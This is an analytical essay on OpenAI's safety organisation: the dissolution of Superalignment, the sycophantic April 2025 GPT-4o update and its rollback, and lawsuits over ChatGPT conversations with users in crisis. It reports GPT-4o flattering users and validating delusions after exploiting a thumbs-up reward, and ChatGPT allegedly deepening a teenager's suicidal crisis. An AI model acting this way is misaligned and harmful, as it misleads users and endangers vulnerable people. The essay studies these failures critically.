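Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to the promised 20%. It received a share of the ordinary computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more capacity between budget rounds, but executives routinely refused the team. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. In April 2026 the *New Yorker* put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

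That figure might still be technically consistent with the promise if most of the computing power was due in the fourth year, which ends in July 2027. But it is hard to believe that OpenAI was planning to provide so much at the end when it turned down the team's smaller requests and disbanded it within a year.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortages began. Five said they got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman with Sutskever's vote and then reinstated him after the staff rebelled. Sutskever did not return to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortages had been there from the start. If the five are right, losing a powerful ally caused much of the problem, while the other account suggests that even a chief scientist could not get the team what OpenAI had promised. In both accounts,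 the team depended on executives who also had products to ship.

The sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their equity in OpenAI if they spoke openly. Leike made much the same complaint under his own name when he resigned in May 2024, writing on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). He said his disagreement with the leadership over the company's priorities had reached "a breaking point". He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that OpenAI should put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former AI alignment head slams company's lack of safety priorities*.

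### The dissolution, and where the people went

Sutskever and Leike announced their departures within days of each other. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. It said it had folded the researchers into its broader research arm rather than keep them "cloistered", as Holmes put it in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. Despite the headline, Holmes thought critics had good reason to be skeptical.

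OpenAI's explanation is somewhat persuasive, because members of a separate team that cannot get chips might get more done inside a larger project that has chips. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike in a post calling for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on future ones.

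OpenAI's later post, *How we think about safety and alignment*, goes further in this direction. The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person across most kinds of work, to arrive suddenly, but it now expects AGI to develop more continuously. If that is right, researchers can learn a lot about the problems of future systems by studying current models, and there is less reason to have a separate team for future systems. It isn't clear whether this view led OpenAI to dissolve the team in 2024 or whether the company developed it afterwards.

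A few days after the dissolution, the law professor Peter Salib drew a much harsher conclusion in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024). He argued that Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to prestigious work on making models more capable, so they were not simply defending an obsolete department. He also thought that ten months was too short to justify disbanding the team, even if OpenAI had come to doubt the danger. His argument about the two leaders' motives is persuasive, but he treats the end of the team as the end of the work and does not discuss whether the other 25 people carried it on elsewhere.

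The evidence on that point is thin. Leike went to Anthropic, as did John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, and Sutskever founded his own company. Pavel Izmailov, one of the experiment's main authors, probably changed jobs before the dissolution, because an OpenAI event page that still billed his talk as the Superalignment team's said he had moved to research on reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety across the company and that only about 16 were left by August. He described people "individually giving up". His count was unofficial, and he gave it four months after leaving.

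Two years later, OpenAI board member Zico Kolter testified in the trial over Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He said that about 200 people worked on safety and that other teams were doing some of the research that the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams used to do, according to The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). The current teams he listed included an alignment team, which helps train models to fit human values. His figure cannot be compared with Kokotajlo's 16 because it also includes people who build guardrails, run evaluations and investigate misuse.

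### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage's AGI Readiness team worked on the policies that OpenAI and society would need before AGI arrived. According to Piedmont Exedra, former member Rosie Campbell testified at the same trial that the team was particularly worried about a few companies controlling most of the world's AI capability. Like Superalignment, the team was preparing for future AI, but it studied whether institutions could cope with such a model rather than how to train and test one.

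Brundage announced in October 2024 that he was leaving and that OpenAI was disbanding his team. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reports that the economics group went to Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, and that OpenAI distributed the others "among other teams", which Brundage did not name. In a statement to Meyer, OpenAI wished Brundage well and said that independent work would give him a wider impact. The statement gives a reason for his departure but does not explain why the company needed no successor to lead his team.

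OpenAI had already narrowed Brundage's job. He had developed safety tests and studied current AI policy, but by the end he dealt only with the arrival of AGI. Meyer suggests that he lost parts of his work to more senior newcomers, which is common in a fast-growing company. His reasons for leaving were milder than Leike's. He wanted fewer limits on what he could publish, and he thought outsiders would take his warnings more seriously if he no longer worked in the industry. He also wrote that no leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree.

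OpenAI formed another group, Mission Alignment, in September 2024 and disbanded it in February 2026. Gizmodo's timeline gives no reason for the closure but says the group "seems to have been" the successor to Superalignment. There is little evidence that Mission Alignment took over Superalignment's research, despite the similar name. Its leader, Josh Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" when it closed, and a different executive was head of alignment later that year. In May 2026, OpenAI's chief futurist was among the witnesses who disputed Musk's claim that the company had abandoned its safety commitments, according to Miller (2026), in *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*. Achiam resigned later in the year.

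### Which work lost its owner

Much of OpenAI's safety work continued after May 2024. The Safety Systems and Preparedness teams kept their roles for the time being, and in a safety update OpenAI credited its progress to "practical alignment, safety systems, and post-training research". Each of these helps prepare the next model for release, so people responsible for products have a reason to ask for it.

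The four-year superalignment project had no executive or team with an obvious use for its results. Kolter said parts of it survived, but he named no team responsible for working out how to supervise systems smarter than people. The project's deadline also seems to have lapsed when the team was dissolved. Individual researchers in other groups may still study the question, but they have to fit it around their group's priorities. Much the same happened to AGI Readiness's policy work. Its economic research went to a named executive who had an obvious use for it, but no one is publicly known to have taken over the broader question of whether OpenAI was ready for AGI.

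However, Superalignment never had full control over the work it was responsible for. It had to ask others for computing power, and OpenAI's public documents give it no power to hold a release. Dissolving the team therefore removed the people assigned to the work, but did not remove a veto over releases. In 2023, OpenAI's pre-launch risk checks were the job of another team, Preparedness. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), that team scored models on four kinds of catastrophic risk and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which advised the company's leaders. Superalignment was one of several teams that Preparedness could ask for help.

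### Did the team leave current faults to others?

One criticism of a separate team for future models is that it lets its members ignore faults such as deception and sycophancy in the models people already use. OpenAI did divide the work this way on paper, describing the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on ChatGPT and on problems such as misuse, bias, and "addiction and overreliance". Leike said that most of the previous alignment team had joined the new one, AIwire reported. One of the previous team's three lines of work had been training models with human feedback, which is how OpenAI shaped ChatGPT. People with experience of current models therefore moved to a team whose stated focus was future ones, though it isn't known how much of their old work they gave up.

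The team's research was closer to the product than its name suggests. It experimented on existing models, including with ChatGPT's preference data, and Burns and colleagues hoped their methods would be useful before anyone built a superhuman system. Sycophancy is a small, present-day version of the problem they studied. If raters prefer flattery, their ratings are a faulty training signal, and the model should ideally learn what they meant to reward rather than what they rewarded. The team's method worked poorly on preferences of this kind, so it had no finished remedy to withhold from ChatGPT.

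Three OpenAI teams dealt with deception. Safety Systems was supposed to keep models from giving false information, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. Preparedness put its deception tests under persuasion, one of its four risk categories, and Superalignment studied how to detect misbehavior that a model's supervisors couldn't recognize. These are different problems, so it was reasonable to give them to different teams. A model that misled users in ordinary conversations, without being unusually persuasive or planning to escape control, would most naturally have been Safety Systems' responsibility.

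Sycophancy was harder to place. OpenAI did not name it in the July 2023 announcement, and the closest item listed there was overreliance. The persuasion scale would probably have missed it too, because it measured how convincing content was, from no more convincing than a low-quality article to convincing enough to make almost anyone act against their own interest. A model can praise a user's bad business plan without being persuasive, because the user already believes in the plan.

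The criticism is therefore right about the division of work, but it doesn't show that the division caused the neglect. Other teams were responsible for current models throughout, and nobody has shown that they did worse because the alignment researchers had moved. OpenAI also released the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users in April 2025, almost a year after it had put those researchers back among its other researchers.

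## The flattering GPT-4o update and the end of a separate model-behavior team

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model flatter people, validate their doubts and anger, and encourage them to act on impulse, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company still had a separate Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, and members of that team noticed before the release that something was wrong. Nobody is known to have noticed the problem with the Gemini pictures in time, so this case is better evidence of who could hold a release and who could change the model.

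Most of what outsiders know comes from two accounts. OpenAI explained the failure a week later in a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In November, the *New York Times* published an investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some speaking with the company's approval and others anonymously. OpenAI had reason to present the release as an honest mistake, and employees who had doubted the update had reason to show they were right. The accounts agree on the outline but differ on several points that affect who was at fault.

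### How a thumbs-up became a reward

OpenAI said it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, mostly to change its personality and make it more helpful. For each update, engineers test many small changes to the training separately and then combine them into a single model. They first train the model on examples of ideal answers. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each score combines several reward signals, weighted differently, for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

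The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One user mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal gives a frank answer to that question 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total score, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.66. If it makes up 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.68. This can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery, and even though the primary signal still scores the frank answer higher. Reinforcement learning repeats such comparisons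 over many answers, so even a small advantage can change the model's habits.

Clicks are also hard to interpret. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, as OpenAI pointed out, but the meaning of a thumbs-up is less clear. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, wondered who regularly clicks it. He thinks OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict the clicks, and that this reward was too easy for GPT-4o to exploit, since reinforcement learning tends to optimize whichever reward is simplest. He also quotes John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who had left for Anthropic, who thought sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. The same person always does both with thumbs data, whereas a paid rater who reads someone else's business plan has no pride invested in it.

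OpenAI's two public explanations don't quite agree on how new it was to train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The first and shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described learning from these ratings as part of how OpenAI normally teaches its models, and said that this time the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The post-mortem called the reward based on the ratings an addition. Willison (2025), in a note with the same title as the post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, took this to be the first time OpenAI had used the ratings in this way. He was surprised, since the company had been collecting them for a couple of years. OpenAI may have used them less directly before, for instance to choose training examples.

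User preferences already had a large influence on GPT-4o by then, according to the *Wall Street Journal* article *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, as quoted in ziyunli's notes. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on which ones they preferred, a method staff called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions with a lot of this training were popular but hardly better at science or reasoning. Engineers kept using the method in later updates, although some colleagues had warned that too much of it could make the model unsafe. If that is right, the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings extended a practice that had worked well commercially, and the April update was less unusual than it looked.

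It remains unclear how much user feedback contributed to the model's sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams found one cause, too much weight on conversations that users had liked. OpenAI's published account, which it called an early assessment, attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The account does not include the obvious experiment of retraining the model with one change removed at a time.

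### The checks before the release

The table below lists OpenAI's checks in the order OpenAI described them. OpenAI did not name the teams that ran them, so the third column relies on Hill and Valentino-DeVries and on OpenAI's earlier description of its Preparedness team.

| Check | What it measured | Who ran it | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts on math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Not known | Generally good, including on behavior |
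| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model felt in conversation, judged by people who knew the Model Spec well | Model Behavior | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly whether it would help a malicious user, plus its answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Not known | Good enough to go on to users |
| Frontier-risk tests and red-teaming, for some releases only | Severe dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and resistance to deliberate attack | Preparedness for frontier risk; otherwise not known | Not known whether OpenAI ran them |
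| A/B tests | Thumbs, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage among a small number of users | Not known; the head of ChatGPT oversaw the update | Users liked the new version |

In an A/B test, a company gives some users a new version and compares their behavior with everyone else's. OpenAI's description makes it fairly clear that this test was flawed. The company had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then tested it partly by counting them, so a model that had learned to win those ratings through flattery would do well because of that fault.

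OpenAI described only its safety evaluations as blocking, meaning that a bad result could stop a release. These evaluations focused on users with bad intentions. OpenAI was also extending its tests for hallucination (making things up) and deception, but had used them more to track overall progress than to block launches. It had no release test for sycophancy.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a different order from OpenAI, which puts expert testing before the A/B tests. They report that engineers made many versions of the update, and tests of intelligence and safety narrowed these down to a handful. OpenAI then tried those on users. A version known inside the company as HH clearly won, and Model Behavior did its vibe check only afterwards. Testers could well have tried the model at more than one stage, and OpenAI may have been listing types of check rather than a strict sequence. But if the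 newspaper's order is right, Model Behavior objected when its opinion was hardest to accept. HH had already beaten the other versions, and acting on the objection would have meant giving up gains the product team had already seen.

### What the testers said, and who overruled them

OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some worried more about a change in the model's tone and style, and some said its behavior felt slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more specific objection from the Model Behavior team, which found HH too eager to keep a conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy. *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of the investigation, says the team warned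 against the release. The *Times* article itself quotes a team member as saying they had reported that HH felt off, but it does not mention a warning against releasing it.

The gap between OpenAI and its employees may stem from what people called the problem. Gushing language is both a matter of tone and a form of sycophancy. The label could still have mattered, because a manager can more easily overrule a complaint about style than one about a breach of the company's own rules. Fortune noted at the time that the Model Spec already prohibited flattering users or agreeing with them all the time.

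OpenAI therefore had a rule against sycophancy and a team that recognized it, but no test to measure it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that work on such a test was under way. Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI also had researchers studying emotional reliance and "mirroring", but it acknowledged that their work had not become part of its model release process.

One study shows how disconnected that research was from release decisions. OpenAI safety researchers and a team at MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users, followed 981 people who used it daily for a month, and published the results in March 2025, a month before the update. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes, though this does not prove that ChatGPT caused them, since lonely people may use it more. The researchers suggested that ChatGPT should nudge people in very long sessions to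 take a break, but they weren't sure how hard to press the product team for it, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and OpenAI did not act on the idea until months later.

Someone at OpenAI then had to choose between the numbers and the testers' judgment. OpenAI wrote that "we" decided to launch because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It did not say who "we" were. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but not that he made the final choice. Model Behavior had the duty to notice problems and presumably some means to get the model changed, but it evidently could not hold the release without persuading someone else.

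The two accounts also differ on which measure of user approval mattered. Four employees told the *Times* that people who tried HH were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day, and by April 2025 the return rate had become an important measure for Turley's team. OpenAI's post-mortem refers only to "usage patterns". Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, defended the measure to the *Times*, saying that people's return shows ChatGPT is useful. That is often true, but people also come back to things that flatter them, and a return rate includes both kinds of visit.

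Lambert thinks many of his acquaintances in AI were wrong to suspect that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flatter people on purpose. He had talked to leading people who train behavior at several laboratories, and he says they weren't thinking at all about keeping users hooked. This fits with the *Times* account. Even if the people training the candidate models ignore return rates completely, a company that picks among those models partly by how often users return will drift toward whatever brings them back. A single choice among a handful of versions would have little effect, but OpenAI made such choices repeatedly.

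Lambert also has some sympathy for the decision. By his estimate, OpenAI has hundreds of signals to check before a release. Models often feel strange, testers often struggle to say why, and researchers are used to trusting what they can measure. If OpenAI held back every update that somebody disliked, it would release very few. Outsiders don't know how often its testers had raised doubts about earlier updates that turned out to be fine. These difficulties are a good reason not to give every tester a veto, but a weaker reason for releasing the model without following up the complaint. OpenAI could have asked HH to judge a few dozen bad business plans and compared its answers with the previous version's, which would probably have taken a day or two.

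### The rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. In the post-mortem, it said it had not announced the update proactively because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. But Sam Altman had posted on X that OpenAI had updated GPT-4o and "improved both intelligence and personality".

Users complained at once. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday afternoon Altman wrote that free users had the old version again and that he hoped paying users would get it later that day. Once everyone agreed there was a fault, the company had no trouble finding people with the authority and tools to fix it quickly.

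OpenAI withdrew the update that users were complaining about, but the version it restored was also sycophantic, though less so. OpenAI told users that they were getting "more balanced" responses, which was true compared with the withdrawn update. But Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that one of these was GG, the late-March version that OpenAI had just restored. GG was better at math, science and coding than its predecessors, and OpenAI did not want to lose these gains by going back further. GPT-4o remained the default until August, and many of the mental-health crises that the *Times* uncovered took place that spring and summer.

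OpenAI adjusted the system prompt of the version it kept. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later acknowledged that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's answers less than further post-training does.

### OpenAI's promise to hold launches over behavior

In the post-mortem, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve the model's behavior before every launch. In its safety review, it would now treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to hold a release. It promised that imperfect measurements or testers' impressions would be enough to hold one, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under that rule, it would probably have held the April update. The company also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a new version early. It said it would announce even small updates, with their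 known limitations.

OpenAI did not say who would apply the new rule, so outsiders cannot tell who, if anyone, got the power to block a launch. Because OpenAI put the change in its safety review, any such power probably went to whoever ran that review rather than to Model Behavior.

OpenAI tested GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, for sycophancy in two ways. On a fixed set of prompts that might draw out a bad answer, the standard version scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. In random samples of real answers from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had no such release test three months earlier. However, in the sycophancy section of GPT-5's system card, it gave no score at which it would have held the model back.

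These figures also call for caution because OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. That was a sensible way to counteract the influence of user approval, but a model can learn to produce whatever scores well, just as it can learn to produce whatever users approve of. If the tests used the same scoring method as the training, the results would partly reflect how well GPT-5 had learned to score highly on that method. OpenAI does not say whether they did. The random samples of real answers at least rule out the possibility that GPT-5 improved only on a fixed list of prompts.

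Tests of emotional reliance came later, in OpenAI's October 2025 *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. It reports new tests for unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT and for conversations in which a user shows signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. OpenAI ran them on the model it had released on October 3 and on the August 15 version, which it had released before the tests existed. The score is the share of answers that did not break OpenAI's policies.

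| Test | August 15 version | October 3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |

OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its models were handling badly, so the August scores do not mean that half of ordinary emotional conversations went wrong. But they do show that OpenAI launched a new default model without a test that it had already admitted was missing from its launch process. It had at least disclosed in August that its measurements of emotional dependency were immature.

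In April 2026, OpenAI reported tests of longer conversations in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). It simulated users pressing the model on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and counted how many of the model's replies stayed within policy over the whole conversation. This is a better way to find faults that build up gradually. The blogger Zvi, in *GPT 5.5*, saw no improvement over earlier models on these measures and objected that they count only policy violations. His objection matters especially for sycophancy, because a model can praise a hopeless business plan without violating any policy on emotional reliance. In August, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT added the company's first tests specifically for users under 18 and said that it was running its safety tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings, which most people use. By September, the card for GPT-6 Astra described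 a system that monitors the model for misaligned behavior whenever it uses tools.

These system cards are good evidence that OpenAI now tests for more kinds of bad behavior, but outsiders can't learn much from them about whether it has kept its main promise, because companies publish system cards for models they have decided to release. Outsiders would learn more from an update that OpenAI held back because its testers disliked the model's manner, even though the A/B results looked good.

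### Fourteen researchers join Post Training

In August 2025, three months after making that promise, OpenAI told staff in a memo that the Model Behavior team would join the larger Post Training team. TechCrunch saw the memo and reported it in September, and an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the changes. According to TechBriefly (2025), which summarized the report, the roughly 14 researchers would now report to Max Schwarzer, the head of Post Training. KnowTechie's *OpenAI reshuffles AI personality team, starts new OAI Labs* names Mark Chen, the chief research officer, as the memo's author. Joanne Jang, who had founded and led Model Behavior, left the team to start OAI Labs, a research team that would invent new interfaces for working with AI.

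The April failure is a good argument for the merger. The fault arose in the mix of rewards, weeks or months before anyone could chat with the finished model. A behavior specialist who sits with the people choosing those rewards can ask what a thumbs-up measures before they train on it. Acting on an objection at that stage means giving up an experiment rather than a launch, as it would after the A/B test. The merger also gave the specialists direct access to the strongest means of changing a model. OpenAI's remark about the limits of system prompts suggests that a team relying on the prompt would have had a fairly weak tool.

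There is less evidence that the merger was needed for any of this. OpenAI trained GPT-5 against sycophancy before releasing it on August 7, so it had turned the problem into a training reward while Model Behavior was still a separate team. The large improvement on emotional reliance came in October, after the memo, but OpenAI credits that update to work with more than 170 mental-health experts and doesn't mention the merger. Its Safety Systems group had also been working on the subject since at least June.

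The argument against the merger is based on the vibe check. In April, the people who said that HH felt off were on a different team from the engineers who built it. After the merger, Schwarzer was responsible for both teams. A tester with doubts about a model would first have to convince the manager whose group built it, and that group is accountable for whether users like the model.

The company's leaders soon asked for more of what users like. Some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Turley declared a "Code Orange", told employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with people, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Sam Altman's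 sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. These signals include one-click feedback like the feedback that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on it and could now benefit from it. He also wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two answers, according to Tangermann in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*. Much of this work would naturally fall to Post Training, and a separate Model Behavior team could have objected from outside the group that had to carry out the order.

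OpenAI might not have listened to a separate team. Model Behavior was independent in April and still lost the argument, so the merger eliminated a separate team that could object to decisions but not block them. OpenAI has also been willing to disappoint users who wanted the old manner back. In January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, despite protests from people who felt attached to it. Low use made this easier. By the company's figures, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose the model each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at perhaps 100,000 people.

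Whether the merger did harm depends mostly on whether OpenAI kept its May promise, and no public evidence settles that. If someone in the safety review can now hold back a release because of a model's personality, it matters little that the behavior specialists work for Post Training, and their early access is mostly a gain. Otherwise, the merger removed the team most likely to object, and nothing replaced it.

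It is also unclear who is responsible for this work in late 2026. Schwarzer announced in March that he was leaving for Anthropic, where he wanted to return to reinforcement learning research, according to exchange4media's *OpenAI’s VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026). Andrea Vallone, a safety researcher who had helped shape ChatGPT's responses to users in crisis, was due to leave at the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis*. The Next Web reported that the safety teams also came under a research executive in July 2026. It is not publicly known whether the former Model Behavior researchers still work as a group, or which of OpenAI's current managers they would tell if the next version felt off.

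## ChatGPT and users in crisis

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later talked to it about suicide for months. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025. Testers had noticed a problem with the GPT-4o update but could not stop its release. In their son's case, the Raines allege that OpenAI's own software detected his crisis hundreds of times while ChatGPT kept talking to him in ways that made it worse.

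### The flags in the Raine complaint

OpenAI runs moderation software that scores messages and images for categories such as self-harm, violence and sexual content. Adam's parents allege in their complaint (*RainevOpenAI Complaint*) that it flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. They say the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. They also say ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded his age. The last image he uploaded, which directly concerned his plans, allegedly scored 0% for self-harm.

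These are allegations, and it isn't clear where the scores come from. Plaintiffs normally file a complaint before the other side has to hand over internal records, so their lawyers may have run OpenAI's moderation tool over Adam's saved chats after his death. In that case, the scores would show what the tool could detect, but not what anyone at OpenAI could have looked up in March 2025. Fortune (2025) also reported that, according to the complaint, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. These counts are weaker evidence than the flags, because ChatGPT's total could include suggestions to call a suicide hotline.

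The family also argues that OpenAI could have ended these conversations or sent them to a person for review. It already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material, according to the complaint as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have had the job of reading such flags. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI described its arrangements in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). A small team reviewed users who seemed to be planning to harm others, and could ban their accounts or refer them to the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police,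 out of respect for users' privacy. That choice is defensible, but because banning a suicidal teenager would not have helped him either, enforcement staff could have done little for him even if they had seen the flags.

### OpenAI's answer and the later suits

In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and blamed his "misuse" of the product, as Thubron reported in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. Its terms of service prohibit users from asking for advice about self-harm. The company also said that the family had quoted the chats selectively, that Adam had told ChatGPT he first had suicidal thoughts at 11, and that he had described asking people around him for help and getting none. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to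 work.

OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources more than 100 times, according to Orlins in *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, a newsletter that sides with the family. This does not contradict the family's account, because a model can repeatedly suggest a hotline and still give harmful answers in between. If both sides' numbers are right, OpenAI's safeguards responded to many individual messages but did not change where the conversation was going.

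The case was ongoing in March 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *Raine v. OpenAI*. Seven more suits had followed in November 2025, four over suicides and three over delusions that ended in psychiatric care. In June 2026 another mother sued over her daughter's death, a case covered in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October. Two allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT caused psychosis, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026).

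The third October suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, well after OpenAI changed how ChatGPT handles such conversations. His parents say he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, and that nobody alerted them in the 23 days before he died, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). By late 2025, OpenAI could alert parents whose children indicated plans to harm themselves. Whether it should have alerted Habib's parents may depend on whether the family had set up OpenAI's parental controls.

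### Why safeguards miss harm that builds slowly

A classifier that judges one message at a time blocks a message or flags it for review if its score is above a threshold. Setting that threshold is difficult because messages about suicide are rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, or 500 in every million. A classifier that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of all other messages would flag 450 messages correctly and about 10,000 wrongly, so about one flag in 23 would be right. If OpenAI ended a conversation at every flag, it would mostly cut off people who were in no danger.

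Twenty flags a week on one account are much stronger evidence of a user in crisis than a single flag, although a novelist working on a dark book might produce as many. A person or a program has to count each account's flags and read the conversation around them to tell the novelist from the user in crisis. The Raines allege that OpenAI had the technology to do this.

Some messages look dangerous only in context. A request for help with a goodbye letter is ordinary from someone changing jobs and alarming from someone who described suicidal thoughts the day before. A classifier given only the request will probably assign it a low risk score in both cases.

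Since early 2023 OpenAI has trained its models to refuse to give self-harm instructions and to respond with sympathy. ChatGPT also directs people who express suicidal intent to a helpline, such as 988 in the US or Samaritans in the UK. In the post it published on the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that these safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The company said ChatGPT might suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. It also said that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and failed to block it.

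OpenAI did not explain why the training weakens. One likely reason is that a model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, so weeks of intimate talk push it toward more of the same. The examples used to teach refusals may also be mostly short. Some harmful replies don't involve a forbidden request, and teaching a model only which requests to refuse doesn't teach it when to tell a teenager to talk to his mother. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from sharing his intentions with his family.

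OpenAI's first response was a plan to send sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer, which it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said later that month that this switch "happens on a per-message basis", in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. The system could still consider earlier messages when it decides whether to switch, but Turley did not say whether it does. In October, a Stanford team working with Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental-health problems. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told the *New York Times* that GPT-5 still could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation.

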